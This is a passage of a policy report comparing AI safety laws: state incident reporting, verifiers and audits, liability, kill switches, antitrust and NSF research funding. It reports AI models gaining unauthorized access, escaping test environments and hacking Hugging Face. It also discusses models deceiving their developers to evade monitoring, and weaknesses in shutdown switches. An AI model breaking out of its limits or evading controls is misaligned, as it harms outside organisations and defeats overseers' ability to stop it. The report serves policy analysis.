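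AI's new hacking abilities explain the timing better than any grant does. According to Bullock, Trahan wrote that the announcement of Anthropic's Mythos in April 2026 had moved her to support the Great American AI Act. He also dates the administration's change of attitude to Mythos. Until then, officials had mostly dismissed national security risks from AI and tried to override state safety laws.

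Accidents added to the pressure. By the end of September, Anthropic had reported four cases in which Claude models gained unauthorized access to other organizations' systems during evaluations. Meta and OpenAI had also disclosed that models had reached beyond their test environments. Jacobs referred to such incidents when she announced the SAFE AI Act.

This evidence is stronger than a resemblance between two texts because some of it comes from the lawmakers themselves. But Hawley and Blumenthal introduced their bill about six months before the Mythos announcement, and a fear of hacking does not explain why Obernolte and Trahan chose private verifiers instead of a government laboratory. Lawmakers in a hurry could use designs already worked out by researchers, some of whom had received money from Open Philanthropy.

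### Are the tests good enough?

Many of the necessary tests do not exist yet. *The uncomfortable truth behind AI debate*, an opinion article in the Washington Examiner, concedes that testers "still can’t say when we’ve tested enough to call a system safe". In *Democratic Governance of Frontier AI*, Khan (2026) raised a similar problem with OpenAI's blueprint, which relies on evaluation methods that researchers have not yet built.

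Part of the difficulty is statistical. Suppose a tester makes 1,000 attempts to get dangerous help from a model, and all of them fail. If the true success rate were 0.3%, the chance of no successes would be 0.997^1000, or about 5%. The tester can therefore be fairly confident only that the rate is below 0.3%. If users made 10 million similar attempts, a 0.3% success rate would mean about 30,000 successes. The calculation also assumes that the tester's attempts resemble those of real attackers, who may be more patient or inventive.

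Tests are much better at revealing danger than at proving safety. A model that breaks into a well-defended network during a test has shown it has that ability, but one that fails may only have lacked the right tools or instructions. This is a reason to use tests to stop particular models, as under the FRONTIER Act's emergency orders, rather than to treat a pass as proof that a release is safe.

Supporters of licensed verifiers expect a private market to improve the tests by attracting investment and skilled staff. ARI's *The Path for Federal Frontier AI Governance* argues that the government must do the testing first, because a private market for independent checks doesn't exist yet and will take time to develop. Approved private firms would gradually take over, while the government kept the power to act. This plan would avoid relying on inexperienced firms in the early years, but CAISI would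 need many more skilled staff, and AI companies can offer them higher salaries.

### Auditors who need their clients

Bullock expects auditors to compete to cause their clients the least difficulty wherever AI companies choose and pay their own auditors. A strict auditor that finds more problems might get less work. Companies will choose and pay their auditors under an Illinois law that takes effect in stages from 2027.

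The FRONTIER Act would bar an auditor and a developer from having a financial interest in each other, apart from payment for the audit. Verifiers would have to disclose their funding and show that they are independent of the AI industry. A verifier would lose its license if models it had verified turned out to lack adequate safeguards, unless it had identified the problem and the developer had ignored its advice. The Government Accountability Office would report every year on whether verifiers were independent.

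But the threat of losing a license works poorly in a small market. Suppose a verifier has four clients that each pay $20 million a year. Losing one client by being strict would cost it $20 million a year, while losing its license would cost it $80 million. Financially, it would gain from leniency only if the chance of losing the license were below 25%. With two clients, the threshold would be 50%. A verifier with one client would lose the same $20 million either way, so it would gain from leniency unless it was certain to lose its license. Since only about five companies would need a verifier at first, many verifiers could have just one or two clients.

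Congress could reduce this pressure by having the Commerce Department assign verifiers and pay them from a fee on developers. Government evaluators inside companies, as in the SAFE AI Act, would not depend on those companies for fees, though some might hope to work for them later.

Outside testers also depend on developers for access. METR, Apollo Research and Transluce, three small groups that do some of the strongest independent work, have had to negotiate for it. The FRONTIER Act would give licensed verifiers a legal right to see a very large developer's unredacted records at any time, so the developer could no longer punish an unwelcome finding by withholding records.

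## State frontier laws and incident reporting

In idea 10, Muehlhauser proposed requiring AI developers to report accidents. Congress has not done this, but three states have. California's SB 53 took effect in January 2026, and New York's RAISE Act and Illinois's SB 315 take effect on January 1, 2027. The laws also require large developers to publish safety plans. But they define reportable incidents so narrowly that a developer might not have to tell any of the three states if a thief copied a frontier model's weights.

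### The models for idea 10

Besides aviation and data breaches, Muehlhauser named "some vulnerability disclosure regimes" as models for idea 10. These systems serve different purposes.

US aircraft operators must notify federal investigators of accidents and some serious incidents. Pilots can also report smaller problems confidentially to the Aviation Safety Reporting System, which NASA runs for the Federal Aviation Administration. NASA removes the names, and a pilot who promptly reports an unintentional violation usually avoids a penalty. Officials therefore learn about near collisions as well as accidents.

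Data breach laws mainly help victims. If a thief takes customers' personal data, the company has to tell those customers so they can change their passwords or watch their bank accounts.

Vulnerability disclosure covers software flaws that attackers may not have found yet. A researcher reports the flaw privately to the software's maker and usually allows time for a fix before publishing it. A public catalog, the CVE list, gives each flaw a number so that other companies can check whether they use the affected software. The Federation of American Scientists has proposed a voluntary national hub for AI incidents, inspired by the aviation system and the CVE list.

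General-purpose AI adds another reason to collect incident reports, because tests before release can't cover incidents that nobody anticipated. *Designing Incident Reporting Systems for Harms from General-Purpose AI* (2025) says that models can show new abilities after release and cause such incidents.

The confidentiality in Muehlhauser's proposal matters because companies have good reason to hide a near miss. If a public report would cost a developer $20 million in lost business, for example, the threat of a $1 million fine would not persuade it to report. If the report were confidential and cost only $50,000 in staff time, even a 10% chance of the fine would make reporting cheaper than silence, which would have an expected cost of $100,000. But with confidential reports, customers and other developers may not learn of a danger in time to protect themselves.

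### Who must report, and to whom

The three statutes are California's *Senate Bill No. 53* (2025), New York's *Responsible AI Safety and Education (RAISE) Act* and Illinois's *Artificial Intelligence Safety Measures Act*. All three cover developers of models trained with more than 10^26 operations, counting any later fine-tuning, and require all of these developers to report incidents. Most of the other duties apply only to large developers, those with more than $500 million in revenue, including affiliates' revenue, in the previous calendar year.

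| | California | New York | Illinois |
|---|---|---|---|
| Takes effect | January 1, 2026 | January 1, 2027 | January 1, 2027, but safety frameworks and audits start in 2028 |
| Deadline for a report | 15 days after discovering the incident | 72 hours after concluding, or having enough facts to reasonably believe, that an incident occurred | 72 hours after having enough facts to reasonably believe that an incident occurred |
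| Recipient | Office of Emergency Services | New office in the Department of Financial Services | State emergency management agency and attorney general |
| First public summary of incidents | From January 1, 2027 | From January 1, 2028 | By January 1, 2029 |
| Maximum fine | $1 million per violation | $1 million, then $3 million for each later violation | $1 million, then $3 million for each later violation |

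If an incident poses an imminent risk of death or serious injury, the developer must tell a suitable authority, such as the police, within 24 hours.

All three states exempt incident reports from their public records laws, though officials may share the reports with other parts of government. The public summaries will combine reports and leave out names. Because the laws cover so few developers, officials may have to omit a lot of detail to keep readers from guessing which company was involved.

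New York and Illinois seem to have made drafting mistakes in their confidentiality rules. Large developers must regularly send each state a summary of the risks from using their models internally. New York's exemption for these summaries cites section 1421, but the duty to send them is in section 1422. Illinois protects whistleblower reports made under section 30, but its whistleblower rules are in section 20. A court would probably read both as the legislatures intended, but a journalist seeking the documents could argue otherwise.

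The fines for failing to report apply only to large developers. A low-revenue start-up that trains a frontier model must still report incidents but faces no fine under these provisions if it doesn't. A $1 million fine is 0.2% of a company's annual revenue if that revenue is $500 million, and 0.01% if it is $10 billion.

New York and Illinois also bar large developers from developing or operating a frontier model in the state unless they have filed a disclosure statement and paid their share of the program's costs. The statement names the company, its main owners and its contacts. This is a register rather than a license, because neither statute lets officials reject a developer whose models they consider unsafe. The register partly matches the tracking half of idea 4, but developers do not have to list their training runs.

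### What counts as an incident

The three laws define a "critical safety incident" in nearly identical words. It can be any of four things:

- Someone accesses, alters or copies a frontier model's weights without authorization, and death or bodily injury results.
- A catastrophic risk materializes and causes harm. The risk must be of a single incident that kills or seriously injures more than 50 people or does over $1 billion in property damage. The model must also have given expert help with a weapon of mass destruction, committed a cyberattack or serious crime without meaningful human oversight, or evaded control.
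- A developer loses control of a model, and death or bodily injury results.
- A model deceives its developer to get around controls or monitoring, in a way that materially increases catastrophic risk. Tests designed to provoke this behavior do not count.

Only the last of these can apply before anyone suffers harm, so it is the closest to the near misses that Muehlhauser wanted companies to report.

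### A theft of model weights

Suppose a large developer discovers at 9 a.m. on Monday, April 5, 2027, that hackers have copied the weights of its best model. It knows of no injuries. At noon on Thursday, April 15, it learns that the hackers used the model to attack a hospital and that a patient was hurt.

| What the developer knows | California | New York and Illinois |
|---|---|---|
| April 5: hackers have the weights, with no known harm | No report | No report |
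| April 15: the theft led to an injury | Report by April 30 | Report by noon on April 18 |
| April 15: other patients are in imminent danger | Also tell a suitable authority by noon on April 16 | Also tell a suitable authority by noon on April 16 |

None of the laws requires a warning in the first ten days, when one could have helped the hospital prepare. The 24-hour rule applies only to a critical safety incident, and the theft does not become one until somebody is hurt. Even then, the developer has to connect the injury to its stolen model, which may be difficult if the hackers run it on their own machines.

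The value of the weights would not change this. All three laws count intangible property, so a loss of over $1 billion could qualify as catastrophic, but only if a model caused the loss in one of the listed ways. If an AI agent had stolen the weights with no meaningful human oversight, the developer might have to report the theft immediately.

New York's legislature originally passed a broader definition, which included unauthorized access to model weights if the event suggested that the model could cause critical harm, according to Mondaq's *New York's RAISE Act*. The National Law Review also lists the theft, accidental release or "escape" of weights. Under that definition, the developer would probably have had to report by 9 a.m. on Thursday, April 8, a week before the injury.

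Governor Kathy Hochul signed the act in December 2025 after the legislature agreed to amend it, and signed the amendment on March 27, 2026, according to *New York Finalizes RAISE Act for Frontier AI Models* (2026). The amendment aligned New York's definition with California's. It also cut the maximum fines, which IAPP's *Hochul enacts New York's AI safety and transparency bill* gives as $10 million for a first violation and $30 million for later ones. The earlier text matched idea 10 much better.

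### Safety frameworks, security and audits

Large developers must also publish a safety framework and follow it. Among other things, the framework must describe how the company decides whether a model is dangerous, what it does about the danger, how it uses outside assessors and how it protects unreleased weights. When the company releases a new frontier model, it must publish summaries of its risk assessments.

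The laws make a company's own promises enforceable, because the attorney general can seek a fine if it breaks them, but none sets a minimum level of safety or security. A specific promise, such as keeping model weights on an isolated network, therefore binds a company far more than a promise of "appropriate" security. New York requires slightly more than California, since its frameworks must describe the company's practices "in detail". New York's new office can also add reporting requirements by regulation.

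Illinois went further by requiring annual audits from 2028. A large developer must hire an independent auditor and show it the unredacted documents. Neither may have a financial interest in the other, and the auditor's fee may not depend on the result. Within 30 days of receiving the auditor's report, the developer must publish a redacted copy and a summary.

These are compliance audits, so they only partly match idea 6. The auditor does not have to test any models.

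### The first year in California

SB 53 did not cover one of the most prominent AI incidents of 2026, in which OpenAI's models escaped a test and hacked Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models and data. State Senator Scott Wiener, the law's author, called the omission a mistake, according to *California’s first AI safety law didn’t cover the first rogue AI hacks* (Pho, 2026). The statute's wording suggests the hack was not covered because it is not known to have injured anyone or caused damage near $1 billion, and because the rule on deception concerns a model that deceives its own developer, not one that breaks into another company.

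OpenAI had opposed SB 53, but after the hack it asked California to strengthen the law (Constantin 2026, *OpenAI asks California to strengthen SB 53 after the hack*). It wanted the state to "expand safeguards" (Chen 2026, *OpenAI calls for California to strengthen its AI safety laws*). This change of position is good evidence that the definition was too narrow, because OpenAI was asking for stricter rules for itself.

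Companies have handled other incidents inconsistently. LawAI's *The EU AI Act Mandates AI Incident Reporting* describes two incidents, one in May 2026 involving the software distribution service RubyGems and a breach of an Australian government health portal in June. OpenAI did not report the RubyGems incident to European regulators and has not said whether it reported the breach. LawAI attributes this partly to uncertainty about what the Act requires. At a later event on AI agents that had escaped containment, LawAI's Mackenzie Arnold said voluntary reports had "proven insufficient" and called for mandatory ones.

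The number of reports California received in the law's first year may become public in 2027, when the Office of Emergency Services must start publishing its summaries. A low number could mean that few serious incidents occurred, that companies hid some, or that most fell outside the definition, as the Hugging Face hack did.

In September 2026 the Midas Project, a watchdog group, said OpenAI may have violated SB 53 with its latest model releases. The group said OpenAI had not published risk assessments it had committed to publish, including for loss of control (Forlini, 2026, *OpenAI may have violated California's AI safety law with latest model releases*). If the group is right, SB 53 gives the attorney general grounds to sue, whereas without the law, breaking such a commitment might have brought only criticism.

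The case also supports an earlier complaint about enforcement. Americans for Responsible Innovation's *Why SB 53 Would be Inadequate as a Federal Standard* (2025) says that California has "no systematic way to verify compliance", so officials have to rely on the press, whistleblowers and their own suspicions. Outside groups are much more likely to notice a missing document than an incident that a company has kept secret.

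Whistleblowers could fill that gap, but SB 53's new protections cover only employees responsible for dealing with the risk of critical safety incidents. Late amendments narrowed the group, according to *California AI Law Created Illusion of Whistleblower Protections* (Winshell, 2025). A salesperson who learned of a hidden incident would have to rely on the state's general whistleblower law.

Two assessments from the fall of 2026 still support the basic approach. The American Enterprise Institute's *Regulating the Frontier* (2026), by John Bailey, calls mandatory transparency the right starting point because AI changes faster than detailed rules can. *Trust but Verify* (2026), a report for the Carnegie Endowment by Singer, Ziosi and colleagues, describes SB 53 as a way to gather evidence for later policies. It calls for California to make sure it receives enough information about serious incidents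 and to build its capacity to check companies' claims.

Events in the first year support both parts of the Carnegie argument. Published commitments gave outsiders something to check, but officials would have learned little about that year's best-known failure through the incident-reporting rules.

### Who wrote the laws

One source of SB 53 was *The California Report on Frontier AI Policy* (2025), which a group of experts wrote for Governor Gavin Newsom under the motto "trust but verify". The legislature praised the report's recommended principles in the statute's findings. Newsom had vetoed SB 1047, a stricter bill by Wiener, in 2024.

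Economic Security California Action, Encode and the Secure AI Project sponsored SB 53, according to the California Legislature's analysis of the bill. The analysis does not cover their funding, and there is no documented grant from Open Philanthropy for their work on the bill. Legislators weakened the bill after lobbying by technology companies, according to *California's AI Safety Law Beats New York's to Finish Line* (Winshell, 2025).

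State Senator Andrew Gounardes and Assemblymember Alex Bores sponsored New York's RAISE Act, according to the *Responsible AI Safety and Education Act* article on Kris Yotam's wiki. State Senator Mary Edly-Allen led the Illinois bill. Both states copied whole definitions from California, so it is unusually easy to trace one law to the next. There is no documented link between any of the three measures and the 2023 list.

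Open Philanthropy's connections are easier to find in the work on implementing SB 53. Two of the Carnegie report's writers joined Coefficient Giving after finishing it, and two others work at GovAI, a longtime grantee. Another now works at the California agency that receives the incident reports. But the report came out more than a year after Newsom signed SB 53, so these connections cannot explain the law's text. Berger and Oehlsen's praise for SB 53 shows only that the foundation's leaders liked the bill.

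### Why the states acted first

The states made their bills easier to pass by requiring less of developers. Partly because of the controversy over SB 1047, legislators emphasized transparency more and liability less, according to the Carnegie Endowment (2025). The leading developers already published safety frameworks voluntarily, as California and New York both noted in their statutes, so the new duties required fairly small changes.

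The Illinois bill had support from both parties. The state Senate passed it 52 to 5 on May 21, 2026, and the House passed it 110 to 0 six days later, according to LegiScan's *IL SB0315* (2026). OpenAI endorsed the bill, according to Engine's *As the state AI patchwork grows in 2026* (2026). The company called this approach "reverse federalism" because a few large states would in effect write the rules for the whole country.

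Passing a law is harder for Congress than for a state legislature, even apart from the 60-vote hurdle in the Senate. A state legislature has to agree only on what developers must do, while Congress also has to agree on whether states may require more.

### The dispute over preemption

In July 2025 the Senate voted 99 to 1 to remove a moratorium on state AI laws from a budget bill. A second attempt in Congress to preempt state laws, or override them with federal law, also failed. In December 2025 President Trump signed an order to pressure states over their AI laws through Justice Department lawsuits and cuts to broadband funding. New York Governor Kathy Hochul still signed the RAISE Act soon afterwards.

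An executive order cannot repeal a state law, so the administration still needed Congress. In March 2026 the White House published a framework for "minimally burdensome" federal rules that would replace state ones (Hayden 2026, *Patchwork or Consensus?*).

Supporters of preemption argue that companies should not have to follow up to 50 sets of rules. Londono (2026) writes in *The Good, the Bad, and the Uncertain*, an article for the libertarian Cato Institute, that a patchwork of state laws is costly and confusing. Engine, which represents start-ups, adds that rules for the largest models also affect the small companies that build products on those models.

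The three frontier laws are weak evidence for this argument so far, because they share their thresholds and most of their definitions. A developer that reports every incident within 72 hours meets the ordinary deadline in all three states, although it has to notify four offices. The argument would be stronger if other states chose different definitions, or if New York's office added many requirements.

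Opponents of preemption fear that Congress would replace the state laws with something weaker. A federal law could also make the rules harder to change just as regulators were discovering their gaps. California can amend its definition of an incident after the Hugging Face hack, but a preemptive law might remove that power, and Congress might take years to make the same change.

The states could set a national standard even if Congress does nothing. The GW Regulatory Studies Center expects many developers to follow the strictest common rules everywhere, as global companies did with Europe's privacy law. Smith (2026) writes in *What the Blue Wave Means for AI Policy* that the midterm elections could bring a federal standard but will not end the patchwork of state laws.

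All three states also provide a way for developers to meet their incident reporting duties by following a federal rule that is at least roughly as strict. Developers would still have to send New York copies of their reports, and Illinois would accept only a federal system that also required independent audits. Congress could therefore create a single reporting system without overriding the states, if its rules were strict enough for them to accept.

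## Liability, emergency shutdown, antitrust and research funding

Muehlhauser proposed clarifying liability law for harm caused by AI (idea 11), creating ways to shut down AI in an emergency (idea 12), exempting safety work from antitrust law (idea 9) and having the government fund safety research (idea 7). Congress has not enacted the first three. The government has funded some safety research, through a program it announced before his post. The state frontier laws let officials fine a developer, but the money does not go to people harmed by AI. They have to sue under existing liability law, according to *Simple summary of AI safety laws*.

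### Negligence and strict liability

Suppose a retailer uses an AI agent to order its stock. To meet a deadline, the agent breaks into a supplier's computers and moves the retailer's order to the front of the queue. The supplier loses $2 million in other business. The supplier never bought the agent and has no contract with the agent's developer.

Under negligence law, the supplier has to prove that the developer did not take reasonable care and that this caused the loss. Courts often compare the cost of a precaution with the expected harm it would have prevented. If the risk of this loss was 5%, the expected loss was $100,000. A developer that left out a $50,000 safeguard against it was probably negligent. If the safeguard cost $300,000, leaving it out was probably reasonable, and the supplier would get nothing.

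Under strict liability, the supplier would only have to prove that the agent caused the loss, and the developer would pay the $2 million in both cases. A developer that cared only about money would still skip the $300,000 safeguard. But it would have more reason to look for a cheaper one, or to keep a risky agent off the market, because it would pay for every loss, not just those a court blamed on carelessness.

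Another obstacle is that courts in many states often reject negligence claims for purely financial losses when the two sides have no contract. The example has both features that Muehlhauser singled out, a financial loss and a model that carries out actions.

Tyler Cowen objected on Marginal Revolution to making the supplier of a general-purpose technology liable. A power company, for example, does not compensate the victims of a burglar who uses an electric drill. The comparison works well for a chatbot, whose user decides what to do with the answer, but less well for the ordering agent, because nobody told it to break in.

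Others object that strict liability would discourage innovation. LawAI replies in a commentary that it only makes developers pay for the harm they cause. That reply leaves out the benefits that developers cannot charge for. Suppose a model would bring the public $10 billion in benefits and cause $3 billion in harm, but its developer would earn only $2 billion from it. Under strict liability, the developer would lose $1 billion by releasing the model, so it would not do so, and society would miss a net gain of $7 billion.

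Liability of either kind also deters developers less when the damage exceeds what they can pay. A company worth $20 billion has no more to lose from a $200 billion disaster than from a $20 billion one. Liability therefore works better for ordinary losses like the supplier's than for the catastrophes that most concerned Muehlhauser, unless developers must also carry insurance.

### SB 1047's duty of care

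The most ambitious attempt to set a standard of care for frontier developers was California's SB 1047, which State Senator Scott Wiener introduced in February 2024. It covered models trained with more than 10^26 operations at a cost of over $100 million, according to *What does SB 1047 do and why is it needed?*, a summary by supporters. It addressed extreme harms, such as a chemical or biological weapon, or a cyberattack that caused $500 million in damage.

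A developer would have had to take reasonable care to prevent such harms. According to the law firm blog Inside Global Tech, the developer would have had to assess each model before release and withhold it if the assessment found an unreasonable risk. It would have had to keep the test results for as long as the model was available, plus five years.

The California Senate Judiciary Committee noted in an analysis that Californians already had a general duty to use ordinary care. Brookings' *Misrepresentations of California's AI safety bill* therefore argued that SB 1047 mostly clarified what reasonable care meant for frontier developers. The bill's text thus matches part of idea 11, but only for extreme harms, so the supplier in the example would have gained nothing from it.

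Under the bill, the original developer also stayed responsible for a model if another company spent less than $10 million fine-tuning it, according to TheZvi's *Guide to SB 1047*. A developer that published its weights could therefore have been responsible for a version altered by someone it didn't know.

Legislators weakened enforcement before the final vote, so that the attorney general could seek a fine only if a violation had caused harm or created an imminent threat to public safety. The maximum fine for a first violation was 10% of the cost of the computing power used in training, or $10 million for a $100 million model. That is 2% of the $500 million in damage the bill was meant to prevent, although the state could also have sued for damages.

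LawAI's commentary criticized this approach because a developer could escape the consequences of a disaster if the attorney general failed to prove that its safety plan was inadequate. Developers might then focus on paperwork that would protect them in court.

In July 2026 the Future of Life Institute, a nonprofit that campaigns on AI risk, offered state legislatures a stricter alternative. Its *AI Responsibility for Catastrophic Harm Act* (2026) would impose strict liability for catastrophic harm from frontier models and treat their development as an ultrahazardous activity, a legal category that traditionally includes blasting with explosives. According to the institute's summary (2026), victims could sue individually or as a class within six years of discovering the injury, and developers could not use contracts to pass the cost to their customers. Negligence claims would remain available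 for smaller losses.

SB 1047 is more closely connected to Open Philanthropy than the later state laws are. One of its official sponsors was the political arm of the Center for AI Safety. Open Philanthropy had funded the Center itself, but made its exit grant in October 2023, four months before Wiener introduced the bill. The timing makes it unlikely that this grant paid for the campaign for the bill. The bill resembles several of the twelve ideas, but there is no evidence that the sponsors worked from Muehlhauser's list.

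### Federal liability bills

Members of Congress have proposed both more and less liability for developers since 2025.

| Proposal | Date | What it would do |
|---|---|---|
| RISE Act | June 2025 | Protect developers from some lawsuits if they disclose how they trained and tested their models |
| AI LEAD Act | September 2025 | Treat AI systems as products, so that victims could sue over defective design or missing warnings |
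| CLAIM Act | Draft, October 2026 | Clarify developers' liability for harm by their agents, and make it easier for third parties to sue |
| SAFE AI Act | Outline, November 2026 | Impose civil penalties on developers that break federal safety rules |

Senator Cynthia Lummis, a Republican, introduced the RISE Act, which VentureBeat's *Senator's RISE Act would require AI developers to list training data* (2025) called the first stand-alone bill to combine a conditional liability shield with a transparency requirement. Muehlhauser wanted clearer liability rules to make developers spend more on safety. The bill would clarify the law, but partly by removing liability, which weakens that incentive unless the required disclosures make up for it.

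Representative Lori Trahan's CLAIM Act is the closest match for idea 11, because it concerns harm by AI agents (Wu 2026, *Democrat rolls out AI liability proposal*). The draft is meant to help third parties like the supplier in the example. Law360's *House, Senate Dems Pitch Plans To Clamp Down On AI Harms* reports that Trahan released it on the same day as Senator Maria Cantwell's framework for catastrophic risks. There is no documented link between Trahan's draft and the 2023 list.

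The SAFE AI Act is mainly about safety rules. When its sponsors published their outline, Representative Sara Jacobs promised "civil penalties for violations" in her office's announcement. A civil penalty goes to the government, so it might deter a careless developer but would not repay the supplier. The announcement did not include a new right for victims to sue. A federal safety rule could still help them indirectly, because courts often treat a violation as evidence of negligence.

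Congress had passed none of these proposals by December 2026, so state law still decides most cases. The Great American AI Act would override state rules on frontier development but let states apply their product liability laws to AI, according to American Action Forum's *Breaking Down the Great American Artificial Intelligence Act*.

Courts have begun to clarify the law themselves. In May 2025 a federal judge in Florida let a mother pursue product liability claims against the chatbot company Character.AI over her son's suicide. The two sides later settled, so no appeals court ruled on whether a chatbot counts as a product.

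### Cutoff switches on and off the network

The power switch in idea 12 would be at the data center and not connected to any network. It would also have to cut off the backup batteries and generators, because they keep the machines running when the main supply fails.

As an example of what can happen without an emergency shutdown mechanism, Muehlhauser cited a fire unrelated to AI. In March 2021, it destroyed a large, modern data center in Strasbourg that belonged to the French cloud company OVHcloud. The site had no general power cutoff, and firefighters faced live electrical equipment for about three hours before technicians managed to cut the power.

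An emergency shutdown during training need not be expensive, because developers regularly save a model's progress so they can resume after a fault. If a cluster of 100,000 chips saves every hour, a sudden shutdown wastes at most 100,000 chip-hours, worth $200,000 to $400,000 at $2 to $4 per chip-hour, plus the time needed to restart. An operator could accept several false alarms at that cost. Cutting power to a data center that serves hospitals or banks could do far more damage.

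A remote switch works faster when nobody is on site, but attackers could forge the command and shut down a data center that was working properly, or block a real command so that a dangerous system kept running.

It is hard to design a shutdown switch that attackers can neither trigger nor block. If the machines stop whenever they lose contact with the control center, an attacker could shut down the data center just by cutting its connection. If they keep running, cutting the connection defeats the switch. An AI model that is good at hacking could exploit the same weakness.

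A switch that is not connected to the network avoids these attacks, but it works only if someone is willing to use it and has been told when. It also shuts down only one site, so if a model has copied itself elsewhere or a thief has taken the weights, the other copies will keep running.

### SB 1047's shutdown rule and the veto

California's SB 1047, the *Safe and Secure Innovation for Frontier Artificial Intelligence Models Act*, would have turned much of idea 12 into law. Before training a covered model, a developer would have had to be able to "promptly enact a full shutdown", which meant stopping the training and every copy of the model under the developer's control. The developer would also have had to consider whether a shutdown might disrupt critical infrastructure.

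The bill would have required companies that rented out large clusters to be able to shut down the machines a customer was using to train or run such models. It did not require a power switch that was disconnected from the network, so a developer could have relied on software.

Limiting the shutdown requirement to copies under the developer's control addressed a complaint from companies that publish model weights, who cannot switch off a model on someone else's computer. It also left out the most difficult cases, since a developer could comply fully and still be unable to stop a stolen model.

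Governor Gavin Newsom vetoed the bill on September 29, 2024. He objected that it covered only the largest and most expensive models and could give the public a false sense of security, because smaller, specialized models might prove just as dangerous. He also thought it should have considered whether a system was used in high-risk settings, made critical decisions or handled sensitive data. He wanted rules based on evidence about how AI was developing. He did not single out the shutdown requirement in his veto message.

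Newsom's objection to SB 1047's threshold is hard to reconcile with his signing of SB 53 a year later, since SB 53 also applies to models above 10^26 operations. The more important difference is probably that SB 53 requires less of developers, with no shutdown requirement and no general duty of care. OpenAI, Google and Meta had opposed SB 1047, while Anthropic concluded after the amendments that the bill's benefits probably outweighed its costs.

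The disagreement about evidence was more substantial. A 2025 analysis for the California State Assembly quoted a warning that early measures might prove unnecessary, but that waiting for stronger evidence could leave society unprepared if AI advanced suddenly. A shutdown capability is among the easier measures to justify under this uncertainty, because it costs relatively little to maintain and doesn't disrupt the work of a developer that never faces an emergency.

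### Halting powers since the veto

In July 2026 OpenAI disclosed that two of its models had escaped a test environment. Days later, Representatives Ted Lieu, a Democrat, and Nathaniel Moran, a Republican, introduced the AI Kill Switch Act. The bill would require developers of the most advanced systems to be able to slow down, suspend or shut down their models, according to *House lawmakers introduce bipartisan AI 'kill switch' bill following OpenAI cyber incident* (2026), from Lieu's office. After consulting the commerce secretary and the director of national intelligence, the Department of Homeland Security could order emergency action against a system that might cause catastrophic harm.

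This goes further than SB 1047, which required the ability to shut a model down but gave no agency the power to order a shutdown. The text closely matches idea 12, but there is no documented link to Muehlhauser's post, and the obvious cause was the OpenAI incident.

An order to slow a model down might be useful when a warning is uncertain, because officials may hesitate to shut down a service that millions of people use. They could instead limit how many copies run at once, or stop the model from using the internet, while investigators find out what happened.

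The FRONTIER Act, the SAFE AI Act and the MONITOR Act would also let officials block a dangerous model, but a developer that has lost control of the model, or cannot find all its copies, might be unable to obey the order.

By December 2026 no federal law specifically required AI developers to maintain a shutdown capability.

### An antitrust safe harbor

Antitrust law forbids agreements between competitors that unreasonably restrict competition. The government can sue companies that break it, and customers who sue successfully can collect three times their losses. This can make lawyers cautious about any meeting between rivals, including one about safety.

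The danger depends on what the companies share or agree to. If one developer tells another about a trick that gets around both companies' safeguards, customers are likely to benefit. If the two exchange prices or release dates, they could use the information to compete less. An agreement to delay new models until they pass a safety test is harder to judge, because it could prevent a disaster but also makes customers wait for a product.

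Good intentions may not be a sufficient defense. In 1978 the Supreme Court ruled against a society of professional engineers that had forbidden its members to compete on price. The society argued that low bids would lead to unsafe buildings, but the court refused to accept that competition itself was dangerous. AI developers that agreed to slow down for safety could face a similar ruling.

This could matter for OpenAI's 2018 charter, which promised that OpenAI would stop competing with another safety-conscious project and start helping it if that project came close to building human-level AI first. If two leading companies did this, they might have to explain to a court why their agreement was legal.

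Muehlhauser wanted a narrow safe harbor, a rule that protects specified conduct from antitrust claims. It could let developers share test results and information about security threats and near misses, while still forbidding them to discuss prices, customers or wages. Congress would have to decide whether to include joint delays. Including them would make the exemption more valuable for safety but easier to abuse, since the largest companies might use a delay to protect their existing products.

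Part of this protection already exists for cybersecurity. In 2014 the Justice Department and the Federal Trade Commission said that properly designed sharing of cyber threat information was unlikely to raise antitrust concerns, and Congress passed a law protecting such sharing in 2015. The law was originally due to expire in 2025, and the Great American AI Act would renew it through 2035, according to American Action Forum. Developers could use the 2015 law to warn one another about hackers, but probably not to discuss a model that deceives its operators or to agree on a delay.

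In March 2025 the Frontier Model Forum, an industry group that includes OpenAI, Anthropic, Google and Microsoft, announced that its members had agreed to share information about vulnerabilities, threats and dangerous capabilities. A private agreement cannot exempt anyone from antitrust law, but this one shows that the companies considered some sharing legally safe without an exemption. That weakens the case for a safe harbor that covers only information sharing, but has little effect on the case for one that covers joint delays.

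A developer that wants more certainty can describe a plan to the Justice Department and ask for a letter saying whether the department would challenge it. This is easier than passing legislation, although a favorable letter would not stop customers from suing. The department is not known to have issued such a letter for cooperation on AI safety.

### Funding for safety research

Muehlhauser had warned that loosely defined grants could backfire. For example, a team might use a government grant for research on "reliable AI" to build a coding agent that makes fewer mistakes. Companies would then trust the agent with longer and more important tasks. If nobody had improved the methods for checking its work, the grant would have made the problem worse.

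He linked to "one possible model" for such funding without naming it. The link may have led to the National Science Foundation's Safe Learning-Enabled Systems program, though the post's wording does not confirm this. The program was an obvious candidate because the NSF had announced it seven weeks earlier, with Open Philanthropy and Good Ventures as partners, and the program's rules addressed the danger he described.

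NSF's *Safe Learning-Enabled Systems* (2023) excluded projects that would improve safety mainly by raising ordinary measures of performance, such as accuracy. This would probably have ruled out the reliable coding agent. Applicants had to precisely define the safety property they wanted and explain how they would check it. Methods for interpreting a model's internal logic were eligible. The program also excluded research on protecting systems from adversaries, so it could not support idea 8, on defensive security.

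The planned budget was $20 million over two years. In each round, the foundation expected to make up to five awards of at most $800,000 and up to four of at most $1.5 million, for a total of up to $10 million. Open Philanthropy contributed $5 million of the budget.

NSF later announced $10.9 million for 11 projects. Most concerned robots, self-driving vehicles, power systems or reinforcement learning, in which a system learns by trial and error. Researchers at the University of Virginia planned to generate rare but realistic situations that would make self-driving vehicles fail. Only two projects clearly dealt with generative AI. One, at Harvard, was to develop checks and fail-safes for systems like ChatGPT, and the other was to verify that AI programs obeyed safety constraints as they generated sequences.

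The program therefore fits idea 7 less well than its rules suggest. It avoided paying for general improvements in AI, but most of the money in this announcement went to systems quite different from frontier models. Some of the methods might still apply to frontier models. For example, a team at the University of Wisconsin was working on a technique for detecting unfamiliar data, which could be useful for many kinds of AI.

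Of the twelve ideas, this one has the clearest link between Open Philanthropy and a federal program, because the government named the organization as a partner and took its money. The list cannot have caused the program, which came first. Open Philanthropy also had limited control over the program. Its staff could observe the review of proposals and read the results, but they could not apply for grants, and the National Science Foundation chose the winners.

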